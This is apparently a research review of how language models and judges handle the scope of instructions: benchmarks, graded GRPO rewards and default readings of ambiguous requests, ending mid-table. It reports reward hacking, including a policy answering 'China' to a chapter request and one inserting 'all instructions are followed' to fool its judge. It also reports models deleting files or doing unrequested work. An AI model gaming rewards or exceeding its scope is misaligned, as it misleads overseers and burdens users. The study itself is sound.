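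Conditional constraints, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and otherwise in Chinese, were also harder for judges than simple ones. Wen and colleagues don't report separate results for constraints on one part of a response.

The judges were much better at confirming that a response met a constraint than at detecting a violation. For violations, the F1 score was 0.681 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.496 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.744 for people. For constraints that a response met, most judges had F1 scores above 0.8, but a judge that marked every constraint as met would score about 0.85, because responses met 74.6% of them.

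A better ranking doesn't always lead to a better choice. In one test, judges picked the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. Eight of the 12 language-model judges made better choices by comparing whole responses than by using a checklist. GPT-5 mini's choices, for example, met 85.7% of the constraints without the checklist and 83.8% with it. One likely reason is that a short checklist often gives several responses the same top score. However, comparing whole responses takes more work, because eight responses form 28 pairs.

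### What a checklist leaves out

A checklist that covers only the user's stated requirements gives reports A and B the same score. They also would not form a pair in IF-RewardBench, because neither meets a constraint that the other fails. To distinguish them, a checklist needs an item about text outside the rule's scope, such as whether the third section names the competitors it discusses.

Adding an overall quality score might help, since a judge could notice that A's third section is vague. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines an overall score with scores for individual requirements and the results of automatic checks. But the overall score is a single number, so it doesn't show what lowered it.

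### PersEvalBench

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether judges can recognise when a response over-applies or under-applies preferences from earlier conversations, where assistants often over-personalize. A judge reads a conversation, a new request and one response, then labels the response as correct, as making too little use of what the user said earlier, or as making too much use of it.

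The 403 scenarios average about 27 turns each. In some, the user returns to an earlier task. In others, a preference carries over to a related task, or the earlier conversation has no bearing on the new request. Each specifies whether a piece of information should have no influence on the response, may guide it, or is a requirement it must satisfy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the conversations and two responses for each scenario, one correct and one with a single planned error. The two are meant to be equally accurate, complete and well written, so that a judge can't use general quality to identify the one with the error.

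Scope leakage is the error closest to the competitor example. In one scenario, a woman who rents out a holiday home says that her peak-season bookings are non-refundable. She later plans a family dinner and asks whether to check the restaurant's cancellation policy for Christmas Eve. The correct response tells her to ask about the fee for guests who cancel. The faulty one frames its advice around her own strict policy as a host, which is irrelevant to her question as a customer.

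The table gives an example of each of the nine error types and the percentage that four judges recognised. The last row shows how often they labelled a correct response as an error.

| Error | Example | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Under-application** | | | | | |
| Complete omission | Recommends a gym's nutrition station for a child, ignoring her peanut allergy | 63.6 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 15.9 |
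| Partial omission | Suggests gifts that work with Android but exceed the budget | 48.7 | 61.5 | 51.3 | 17.9 |
| Explicit violation | Urges a nurse on rotating shifts to join a structured programme now | 44.7 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 23.4 |
| **Over-application** | | | | | |
| Irrelevant use | Applies a dislike of tribute acts to a choice of restaurant | 78.1 | 76.6 | 62.5 | 35.9 |
| Scope leakage | Uses a host's cancellation policy to advise her as a diner | 70.5 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 29.5 |
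| Unsupported inference | Assumes a tight budget because the user once skipped an expensive trip | 90.7 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 62.8 |
| **Misapplied information** | | | | | |
| Stale use | Insists on online courses after the user has accepted hybrid ones | 61.3 | 74.2 | 77.4 | 25.8 |
| Over-dominance | Makes a mild preference for a female doctor the main criterion in an urgent search | 42.6 | 27.7 | 25.5 | 10.6 |
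| Underweighting | Mentions a strict daycare pickup time, then suggests juggling other tasks | 93.2 | 86.4 | 93.2 | 63.6 |
| **False alarms** | | 24.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 | 2.5 |

A judge gets credit for an error in the first two groups only if it identifies the right direction. In the third group, either error label counts, because the response gives too much weight to one thing and too little to another. A judge that always answered "too much" would therefore recognise 67.7% of all errors, more than any judge in the table, but it would also reject every correct response. Qwen3-32B has few false alarms mainly because it seldom reports an error.

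### How the judges compare with people

Two people judged the responses for 100 of the scenarios, with the same information as the models. The table compares their average with the four judges' results on those scenarios. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but did not publish its individual results.

| Judge | Under-application | Over-application | Misapplied information | False alarms |
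|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

Each person recognised 34 of the 36 cases of under-application, while the best judge in the table recognised 23. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. However, people missed almost half of the over-application errors, and two of the models caught more of them than people did. People may not mind an unnecessary reference to something they said earlier. If so, human preference data will contain few complaints about over-application, and a reward model trained on that data will have little chance to learn that it is an error.

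Some of the labels are also debatable. Two other people checked 100 of the faulty responses and found the planned error in 88, including only seven of the ten meant to have scope leakage. Liu and colleagues corrected the other 12 but didn't have the remaining 303 checked this way. At the same rate, perhaps 36 of those have the wrong label.

### Mistaking under-application for over-application

The judges often noticed an error but mistook its direction. Across all five models, they labelled 26.6% of the under-application errors as over-application. The reverse mistake was much less common. Some of the faulty responses also contained an unplanned over-application error, but excluding them lowered the rate only to 21.1%.

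Liu and colleagues read the judges' explanations for all 173 of these mistakes. Every explanation cited something the user had really said, but misjudged whether, where or how strongly it applied. Such mistakes could do damage in training. For example, if a developer used the judge's labels to correct an assistant that ignored a peanut allergy, the assistant would learn to rely less on what users had told it.

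Highlighting the relevant passages in the conversation raised overall recognition only slightly, by 4.0 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, 1.5 for GLM-5, 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.2 for Qwen3-32B. The judges therefore seem to have trouble mainly with working out how the information applies, rather than with finding it.

Judges need to see the earlier conversation. In a test on 50 scenarios, removing the turns that stated the applicable preference raised the false alarm rate from 12.4% to 67.6%, while removing the same number of unrelated turns raised it only to 14.4%. When the user's request is missing, a response that follows it can look as if it invented a preference. A developer who shows a judge only the latest message therefore risks penalising correct personalisation.

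Changing the prompt seemed to affect how readily the judges reported errors (response bias, in signal detection theory) more than how well they distinguished errors from non-errors (sensitivity). Asking for the evidence first raised Kimi K2.5's recognition rate from 66.5% to 71.0%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 24.6% to 29.0%. Asking for a table of which preferences applied lowered the two rates to 60.3% and 16.1%.

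When the judges saw both responses at once, they picked the correct one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 5, the correct one scored higher in only 63.0% of pairs, but most of the rest were ties, and the faulty response scored higher in only about 1%. Breaking the ties at random would raise the 63.0% to about 81%, so much of the difference comes from the coarse scale. The direct comparison also benefited from pairs that differed mainly in how they used the user's preferences, which ordinary training data rarely offer.

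## Training with rewards that respect scope

A test is less informative when its judge often gives different responses the same score. These ties are more harmful in training, because a policy learns only from differences between rewards. They are especially common when a constraint covers many parts of a response, such as every sentence.

### Why pass-or-fail rewards give little signal

Most of the methods below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's reward R with the group's average:

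advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose a rule limits every sentence to 15 words, and each sentence the policy writes independently has an 80% chance of keeping to the limit. A ten-sentence response then passes about 11% of the time, and in 40% of groups of eight responses, none passes. With twenty sentences per response, none passes in 91% of groups. A response with one long sentence gets the same zero reward as a response with ten, so the policy gets no credit for coming close.

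One workaround is to train on prompts that the policy sometimes passes. *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from 2026, rewards a response only if it satisfies every item on a checklist. It drops prompts that the policy passes more than 80% of the time, and prompts that a teacher model fails four times in a row. The second filter probably removes many prompts with constraints that apply to every sentence.

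Another workaround is to add constraints gradually. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) started with one constraint per instruction and worked up to five. Without this curriculum, rewards were sparser, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.9 to 4.0 points lower on five benchmarks. But a curriculum can't help much when a single constraint already covers twenty sentences.

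### How ScopeIF measures a response

*ScopeIF*, the training method from Wen and colleagues, gives partial credit within a constraint. It first has to measure each segment that the constraint covers:

1. Before training, a language model lists what has to be counted for each constraint, such as the number of words in each sentence.
2. The judge reads the instruction, the constraint and the response. If counting would help, it writes a short Python function for that response and copies out the passages the function should examine.
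3. An interpreter runs the function and returns the results.
4. The judge records a measured value and an allowed range for each segment. It can overrule the function if the result is obviously wrong.

The judge can therefore find a summary titled "Overview", which a fixed program would miss.

The function has to suit the response being judged. When GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest judge tested, wrote the function without seeing the response, its agreement with human labels fell from 93.5% to 92.2%, which eliminated the small benefit of using tools. Weaker judges gained more from tools. Qwen3-32B's agreement, for example, rose from 82.0% to 88.1%. A judge that passed everything would have scored 66%, because people had marked about a third of the constraints as violated.

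GRPO depends on comparisons, so agreement about pairs of responses is more relevant. GPT-OSS-120B with tools agreed with people 84.2% of the time on which of two responses met more constraints, or whether they tied. Without tools it agreed 81.0% of the time, and fixed rules agreed 73.8%. The human labels recorded only whether each constraint was met, so these figures don't show how accurately the judge measures the size of a violation, which the reward also uses.

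### From measurements to a reward

Let d be the distance between a segment's measured value and the nearest allowed value, so d is zero if the segment complies. The segment's score r is:

v = d / s

r = exp(−αv)

Wen and colleagues set α to 3. The normalizer s makes violations of different kinds comparable. For a range from l to u, s is the midpoint, (l + u) / 2, or 1, whichever is larger. If there is no upper limit, s is l or 1, whichever is larger.

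A limit of 15 words allows anything from 0 to 15, so s is 7.5. Suppose a response has four sentences, of 12, 15, 18 and 21 words:

| Words | Words over the limit (d) | Violation (v) | Score (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 18 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 21 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.09 |

The constraint's graded score g is the geometric mean of the segment scores. Here it is the fourth root of 1 × 1 × 0.30 × 0.09, or about 0.41.

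The reward for the whole response combines the number of constraints met with the average graded score of those that failed:

R = (constraints met + average g of failed constraints) / total constraints

If the response also meets a second constraint, such as including a keyword, R is (1 + 0.41) / 2, or about 0.70. Scoring each constraint as pass or fail would give 0.5, and an all-or-nothing reward would give 0. If the policy shortens the longest sentence from 21 words to 18, R rises to 0.77, while the other two rewards stay the same.

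The normalizer makes some constraints much stricter than others. If each sentence had to have exactly 15 words, s would be 15, and an 18-word sentence would score 0.55 instead of 0.30. For a ban, s is 1, so one forbidden word lowers the score to 0.05 and a second to 0.002. Bans are therefore almost pass-or-fail, although GRPO can magnify small differences when the responses in a group otherwise score the same.

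The geometric mean also has a weakness. Because it equals exp(−α × the average violation), a policy can raise it by adding compliant sentences. In the example, four more short sentences would raise g from 0.41 to 0.64 without fixing either long one, though full compliance would still earn more.

Making the graded score secondary to the count of constraints met keeps near misses from outweighing success. For example, given an instruction with four constraints, one response might meet two and fail the others badly, while another meets one and narrowly misses three, scoring 0.8 on each miss. A plain average of the graded scores gives the first response about 0.5 and the second 0.85, but *ScopeIF* gives them 0.5 and 0.45. That order makes sense if a program will reject any deviation, but a person reading the text might well prefer the second response.

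### What the training achieved

Wen and colleagues trained two small models on 16,968 generated instructions with one to twelve constraints each. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with different rewards. The first column averages scores on IFEval, IFBench, IFHierBench and *ScopeIF*'s own test, and the other columns come from *ScopeIF*'s test alone.

| Reward | Average of four benchmarks | Whole instructions | Individual constraints | Nested constraints |
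|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.2 | 7.2 | 43.8 | 32.7 |
| All-or-nothing | 49.4 | 14.2 | 55.1 | 49.1 |
| Pass or fail for each constraint | 53.3 | 17.7 | 61.9 | 56.0 |
| Plain average of graded scores | 53.5 | 16.0 | 62.2 | not reported |
| *ScopeIF* | 55.2 | 19.6 | 64.9 | 61.2 |

The graded reward helped, but much of the improvement came from the new instructions and checker. The best of three earlier training frameworks averaged 47.0 with the same model. Training with the new instructions and checker raised the average to 53.3 with ordinary scoring of each constraint, and the full *ScopeIF* reward added 1.9 points. A plain average of graded scores was barely better than pass-or-fail scoring, so partial credit seems to help much only when the count of constraints met takes priority over it.

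Nested constraints improved the most, from 32.7% met to 61.2%, but the trained model still met every constraint on fewer than one instruction in five. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and scored this test, so a benchmark scored by fixed programs is a useful check. The training also helped on one such benchmark, IFHierBench, where the share of individual constraints met rose from 25.5% to 36.6% and the share of nested prompts with every constraint met rose from 15.0% to 21.7%.

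Grading improved results over pass-or-fail scoring, but the gains fit the sparse-reward explanation only loosely. If sparse rewards were the main problem, grading should help most with constraints that apply to every unit of a kind. For Qwen3-8B, it added only 1.0 point on those constraints, compared with 5.2 on nested ones. For Qwen3-4B, it added 5.5 points on constraints that apply to every unit and 9.2 on conditional ones.

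He, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking of rewards in *AdvancedIF*. They trained Llama 4 Maverick on instructions with checklists and tested how often it met every item. An all-or-nothing reward raised its average from 51.4% to 58.1%, while a reward for the share of items met raised it to 53.6%. They report an average of 55.7% for a mixture of the two, but its scores on the three parts of the test average 52.8%. Rewarding the share of items met worked better on conversations with several turns, at 64.4% compared with 56.4%.

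Both findings make sense if the best reward depends on how often the policy already succeeds. Maverick passed about half of the test prompts before training, so an all-or-nothing reward would often have separated good responses from bad ones. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, passed only 7.2% of *ScopeIF*'s instructions. He and colleagues' test also gave no credit for partial success, which favours a reward that gives none either.

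Even a graded reward doesn't indicate which sentences were too long. *ScopeIF* measures every sentence but combines the measurements into one number, and GRPO applies that number to the whole response. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes such response-level scores as sparse and ambiguous, and proposes rewards for individual tokens instead.

### Rewards for conditions and lapsed instructions

A reward can also take conditions into account. *LsrIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) trains models on instructions with "if" and "else" branches. GPT-4.1 decides from the input whether the condition holds, and only the branch that applies counts towards the reward. Averaging over both branches would reward the policy for following a rule that didn't apply.

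Removing this feature lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 71.5 to 67.9 on IFEval and from 47.0 to 44.0 on CFBench. Neither benchmark isolates conditional rules, so these results don't show that the feature made the model better at reading conditions.

The *LsrIF* reward also leaves out the inactive branch, so it does not penalise a response for following that branch. Suppose the rule is "If the letter is a complaint, offer a refund; otherwise thank the customer." If the customer writes with praise, a reply that thanks them and also offers a refund would earn the full reward.

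Yang's reward for changing instructions does include a penalty for over-application:

reward = share of current constraints met − λ × share of lapsed instructions still followed

Both shares are weighted, so a policy loses more for following an instruction that the user has just withdrawn. Replaced limits are exempt if a response can meet them by chance.

The penalty needs a judge that is cautious about deciding that a lapsed instruction was followed, so Yang counts one as followed only if its score is at least 0.75 out of 1. Without that threshold, judging errors alone would have caused 77.8% of candidate training turns with 18 lapsed instructions to be rejected. The main experiments test the whole method at once, so they don't show how much the penalty contributes.

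### When checkable constraints are the whole reward

A reward can apply every constraint to the right text and still train the policy to neglect the task. IFTrain, a training set that Pyatkin and colleagues released with IFBench, uses programs to check constraints on ordinary requests, but the programs don't check whether the response does what the user asked. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that using only checkable constraints is limiting and that such constraints can seem contrived. They also tried adding a reward model's score for overall quality.

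Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain with the constraint checks alone. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum, while the median response on held-out prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words but scored at least 0.8.

One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times. The model's complete answer was "China", which earned full marks even though the limit on repetition is useful only when there is a chapter to apply it to. This is reward hacking, where a policy raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

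Larger training projects may have a milder version of the problem. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compared three pairs of OLMo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In every pair, the later model met more constraints but wrote worse responses. This is consistent with reward hacking, although other parts of the training stage could have contributed.

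### LIFT-Train

LIFT-Train, the training counterpart of LIFT-Bench, adds requirements about content. It has 34,258 tasks and uses the benchmark's scoring as its reward. Programs check features such as language and word counts, while a judge reads only the relevant section to decide whether it covers the required content.

Goldstein and colleagues write that a response with perfect formatting but no meaningful document would score close to zero. That estimate seems too low. The tasks have roughly equal numbers of checkable and judged constraints, which together determine 90% of the reward, so such a response could earn about half. It would still score well below one that also covered the content, so training should favour the fuller document.

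With LIFT-Train, the same 7-billion-parameter model's median response length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and none of its high-scoring responses had fewer than 30 words. The table gives its benchmark scores after 180 training steps. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench resemble neither training set.

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
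| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set improved results mainly on the benchmark built to match it. LIFT-Train's gains on the last two tests, 0.9 and 0.3 points, are too small to establish that it improves instruction following in general. The standard error of a score near 40% on AdvancedIF's 1,645 prompts is about 1.2 points. The change in response length is much stronger evidence that LIFT-Train prevents the collapse.

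Response lengths also stayed healthy when Goldstein and colleagues trained on LIFT-Train tasks with no outline, where every constraint covered the whole document. This suggests that the content requirements themselves may keep lengths healthy, whether or not they are tied to sections, although the topics also differed from IFTrain's. Sections still help the judge, which was much more accurate when it saw only the relevant text.

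The scope of the training constraints did affect what the model learned. The table gives Qwen3-32B's average LIFT-Bench scores after training on different mixtures.

| Training tasks | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.691 | 0.604 |
| Sections only | not reported | 0.805 |
| Whole document only | 0.798 | not reported |
| Both | 0.919 | 0.896 |

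Training on either local or global rules improved performance on the other, but training on both worked much better. Presenting the section tasks from easy to hard made no difference, possibly because this reward already gives partial credit, so a curriculum is less necessary.

### The cost of relying on a judge

Rewards for content requirements depend on a judge, which a policy can learn to fool. In He and colleagues' early experiments, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. They trained a better judge and added two items to every checklist, one requiring that the response contain no such remarks and one requiring that its ending be complete. When they removed those items, the behaviour returned.

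Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Precision over Diversity* that an inaccurate judge can cancel the benefit of more varied constraints. When their judge, Qwen3-32B, assessed all of an instruction's constraints together, it caught only 20.9% of violations of constraints that depend on meaning. It caught 54.7% when it assessed constraints one at a time. A policy trained only on constraints that depend on meaning earned about 4% more reward in training than one trained on checkable constraints, but did about 2% worse on tests.

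The paper concludes that training on checkable constraints alone beats training on a mixture, but its averages don't consistently support this. The two approaches scored within 0.6 points of each other on all four models, and each scored higher on two. Still, the checkable constraints made up less than a quarter of the training data, so training on them alone was much more efficient.

This is consistent with the LIFT-Train results. Three of the five benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues used contain only checkable constraints, so they could easily miss a collapse like the one with IFTrain. LIFT-Train also gives its judge one requirement and one section at a time, which makes judging easier. The judge still accepted more than half of the responses that people had marked invalid, so a model trained for longer might learn to exploit it.

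### Scopes these rewards do not reach

All of these rewards use a scope that is fixed in advance. In *ScopeIF*, the model that writes an instruction also lists its constraints, and a filter discards instructions with unclear intent. A policy trained this way practices finding "the last sentence of every paragraph", but not deciding what "in one line" applies to.

The scope of many real instructions depends on meaning, audience or purpose. A hospital might want plain English in the parts of a letter that the patient will act on, but not in the notes for another doctor on the same page, with no heading or keyword to separate them. A judge could try to pick out the right sentences, and the *ScopeIF* formula would work with its selection. But Wen and colleagues built their data around objective constraints, so the judge's 93.5% accuracy doesn't measure how well it makes decisions like this.

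Like the benchmarks' checks, these rewards mostly don't check text outside an instruction's scope, so a policy that applied the summary's sentence limit to the entire report would still receive the full reward from *ScopeIF*. Yang's penalty addresses the equivalent error over time, which is following an instruction when it is not in force, but it doesn't cover bans that have lapsed. LIFT-Train could discourage some over-application because it can require content that a policy would leave out if it applied a rule too broadly.

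Conditional rules create another loophole. *ScopeIF* counts a conditional rule as satisfied when its condition never arises, so a policy can earn the reward for a rule about sentences with "however" by avoiding the word altogether. *ScopeIF* raised Qwen3-8B's score on conditional constraints from 39.0% to 60.1%, but that score doesn't distinguish responses that followed the rule from those that avoided the condition.

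A graded reward can also make a misreading easier to learn. Suppose the judge wrongly applies the summary's ban on competitors' names to the whole report. A correct report with four names outside the summary then scores about 0.000006. The score rises to 0.0001 with three names, 0.05 with one and 1 with none. The policy therefore earns a higher reward for each name it removes, until none are left in the report.

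## What to assume when the scope is left open

The training methods above start from a scope that someone has already settled. Users often leave the scope open, so a system needs a default reading for when neither the wording nor the context makes the scope clear.

Suppose a user is writing a long guide to a housing benefit with a model's help. The first section lists the conditions for applying, and there the user writes "use bullet points here". "Here" could mean that list, the whole section or the whole guide. Three defaults are possible:

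- A literal default keeps to the narrowest reading. The list of conditions gets bullets, and the rest of the guide stays as it is until the user asks for more.
- A purposive default extends the instruction to whatever its purpose covers. If the user wants readers to tick off the conditions, a later list of documents to bring should have bullets too, but the history of the benefit should not.
- A clarifying default asks whether the user means this list or every list in the guide.

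### Comparing the costs

Let p be the probability that the user wants bullets for every list. U is the cost of stopping at the first list when the user wanted them all, O is the cost of changing every list when the user wanted only one, and Q is the cost of a question. The expected costs are:

Keep to the first list: pU

Extend to every list: (1 − p)O

Ask: Q

For example, U might be one minute of the user's time, because missing bullets are easy to see and the user can fix them with one message. O might be five minutes, because the user has to find the unwanted bullets in sections they may already have approved. Answering a question might take half a minute.

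| Chance that the user wants every list changed | Keep to the first list | Extend to every list | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| 70% | 0.7 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| 95% | 0.95 minutes | 0.25 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

On these figures, asking is the best choice when p is between 50% and 90%. If the user has gone home and a question would hold up the work overnight, the delay outweighs the benefit of asking, and the literal reading is the better choice until p reaches O / (U + O), or about 83%. If the guide goes straight to the printer, O is much larger, and asking is worthwhile even when the system is nearly certain.

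The system also has to estimate p. For stored preferences, Feng and colleagues considered how the user would have phrased a different wish. The same method suggests a low p here, because someone who wanted bullets everywhere would probably have said so in the original brief. The inference is weaker when the user reviews the document section by section, because they can only comment on the part in front of them.

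A system can also act on its best guess and tell the user what it assumed. Unwanted bullets take a long time to fix mainly because the user has to find them. If a note listing the changed sections cut O to one minute, asking would never take less time than acting on the more likely reading.

### Anthropic's literal models

*Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide from the model's developer, Anthropic, says that the model takes instructions literally by default. It "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another" or guess at requests that the user left out. The model is most literal at lower effort settings, which limit how much work it puts into a response. Anthropic advises users who want an instruction applied broadly to state the scope, for example by saying that a format applies to every section, not just the first. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* has almost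 the same passage.

A few extra words can get a user bullets throughout the guide, but someone who doesn't know about this default may repeat the request in every section or conclude that the model ignored it.

Anthropic recommends the literal style for automated pipelines and carefully tuned prompts, where predictability matters most. That makes sense because a developer writes such a prompt once and may run it thousands of times. Spelling out the scope takes little effort, while an unexpected extension of it would recur in every run. In a chat, by contrast, the user has to spell out the scope again with each new request.

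A literal reading can also have a wider effect than the user intended. According to Anthropic, when Opus 4.8 reviews code, it may follow an instruction such as "only report high-severity issues" more faithfully than earlier models did. It investigates the code just as thoroughly but does not report the minor bugs it finds. The share of reported bugs that are real typically rises, but the share of real bugs reported can fall. Developers who relied on earlier models to treat the instruction loosely could mistake this drop for a loss of ability.

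Anthropic suggests asking for every finding and its estimated severity, then filtering the results in a separate step. The developer can instead replace "high-severity" with a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could make a test fail.

### Giving the reason for a rule

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers all current Claude models, recommends explaining why a rule exists. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with a sentence explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and won't be able to pronounce ellipses. It adds that Claude "can generalize from the explanation".

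The explanation gives the model grounds to widen the rule to arrows and emojis, which the engine may also mishandle, and to narrow it by keeping an ellipsis in a file that nobody will hear. For the housing guide, the user could write "use bullet points here so that people can tick off what they need", which would cover the list of documents to bring without mentioning it.

Stating the scope explicitly is more predictable than giving a reason, but it covers only the cases the user thought of. A reason can extend the instruction to cases the user didn't foresee, though the model has to judge which ones it applies to. Anthropic recommends both and publishes no figures on how far a literal model like Opus 4.8 will extend a rule once it has the reason. Supplying both is safest for important instructions.

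### Models that do more than the task

Other Claude models tend to do the opposite and extend the task itself. Anthropic describes this in its general guide, in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* and in *Prompting Claude Opus 5*. The table summarises the behaviour Anthropic reports and the instructions it suggests.

| Model | Reported behaviour | Suggested instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Create extra files, abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested | Make only changes that are requested or clearly necessary |
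| Claude Fable 5 | Occasionally takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email | If the user is only describing a problem, report an assessment and stop |
| Claude Opus 5 | Can add steps or apply its own judgement about what the task should be | Deliver what the user asked for, at the intended scope |

These are a developer's descriptions of its own products and include no rates, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often. They also suggest that users can't rely on one default from one model to the next. Opus 4.6 tended to do too much, Opus 4.8 reads prompts literally, and Opus 5 can expand a task again. Anthropic also lists "initiative and scope" among the ways Claude Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5, and approvals among the differences in Claude Fable 5.2.

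The same model can interpret a rule literally and still interpret the task broadly. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 may take "only report high-severity issues" literally, just as Opus 4.8 does. A model could therefore limit bullets to one list, as the user's wording suggests, and still add an unwanted glossary.

Unrequested work takes up the user's time even when it is good, because somebody has to review it. If a bug fix also tidies the surrounding code, the reviewer has to check the tidying too. Unrequested work does much more harm when it is hard to undo. Anthropic says that without guidance, Opus 4.6 might delete files or post to external services. The learned behaviours in *Learning When Skills Work* also often did more harm in the wrong situation than good in the right one.

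Developers don't always agree on what counts as doing too much. Anthropic gives defensive backups of code as an example of Fable 5's unrequested actions, while OpenAI recommends backing up before an irreversible step. Both positions are reasonable, since backups protect work the user presumably wants to keep, but unnecessary ones leave clutter the user has to clean up.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, asks the assistant to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as the literal wording, which is a purposive default. In one example, a developer has told the assistant that it is an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for sports news. The developer never banned other topics, but the assistant should decline because the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions. As a result,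 the user doesn't get an answer that would have been harmless.

The Spec is much stricter about actions. The assistant must not pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically require. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer but must not message that person on its own initiative. The assistant can therefore use a task's purpose to decide how to do the task, but not as permission to take on another one.

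For longer tasks, OpenAI requires a "scope of autonomy", an understanding between the user and the assistant about which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The assistant must stay within that scope even when exceeding the scope seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would produce much better results, the assistant should ask for one.

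When the user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give an answer that holds up on several readings or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. It should also assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. For the housing guide, these rules favour choosing a sensible reading and mentioning it. An agent that could do lasting damage should be more cautious. The Spec gives the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It classes this as misunderstanding the task, which it separates from making mistakes while carrying out the task.

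These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no change to the rules.

The rules on intent and autonomy belong to the Spec's highest level, which developers and users cannot override. Anthropic's general guide gives developers more choice. It includes one sample prompt for having Claude infer the most useful action and proceed, and another for having it change nothing without a clear request. The practical difference may be small, because developers using OpenAI's models can still set the scope by how they design a product. For instance, a coding app with automatic edits switched on already permits the assistant to change code.

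OpenAI's prompting advice also varies by model. The *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* recommends explicit limits on scope, while the *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the outcome and letting the model choose how to reach it. A user can follow both by leaving the method open and specifying which sections the model may change.

### When to ask

Models can ask for clarification too rarely or too often. The older models that Su and Cardie tested rarely asked, even about questions they could identify as ambiguous. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 handles ambiguity better when the prompt includes instructions on clarification. Such instructions may help a model act on ambiguity it can already identify, but they could also lead to more needless questions, because the models Su and Cardie tested called many clear questions ambiguous.

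Recent complaints are often about unnecessary interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 occasionally asks for permission deep into a long session when it already has enough information to continue. A user writing in The Product Compass describes the same habit in Opus 5, which finished its work and then offered to update the documentation five times in one session. This is one person's experience, and the offer is easier to defend than a request for permission to do the requested work. The documentation was outside the literal request but plausibly within its purpose, and updating it without asking might have been the kind of expansion Anthropic warns about.

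Anthropic suggests prompting Opus 5 to make routine decisions itself and to check in only when different readings would lead to materially different work. By that test, the model would rarely need to ask about the bullet points, because reformatting a few lists is quick to reverse. It might need to ask about "rename this field" if the field appears both in a single form and in a database that other programs use.

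The right threshold for asking also depends on whether anyone is there to answer. For agents that run unattended, Anthropic suggests a prompt that tells Fable 5 to proceed with reversible actions that follow from the original request, because a question would block the work. Another of its prompts tells the model to pause only for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, or information that only the user can provide.

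Long tasks strengthen the case for asking early. According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), the model relies on its best guess of what the user wants when it meets something the prompt didn't cover. If each guess has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a task that needs 20 of them has about a 36% chance of going entirely as the user wished.

Asking about each of those 20 points separately would be tiresome, and OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may start approving everything automatically. In its example of a business trip to London, the assistant lists its assumptions once, before booking anything: the dates, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and a preference for non-stop flights. The user can correct any of them in a single reply. A model drafting the housing guide could likewise include "bullets for every list" in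 a short plan before it writes the second section.

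## How to test which reading a system has adopted

One response rarely shows which reading of an instruction a model used. Five kinds of test can narrow down the possibilities, but each has a confound, something other than scope that could produce the same result.

| Test | What it can establish | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | Whether the scope words change behaviour | Any change of wording might have had the same effect |
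| Continuation probabilities | Which reading's responses are more probable under the model | Style and length also affect probability |
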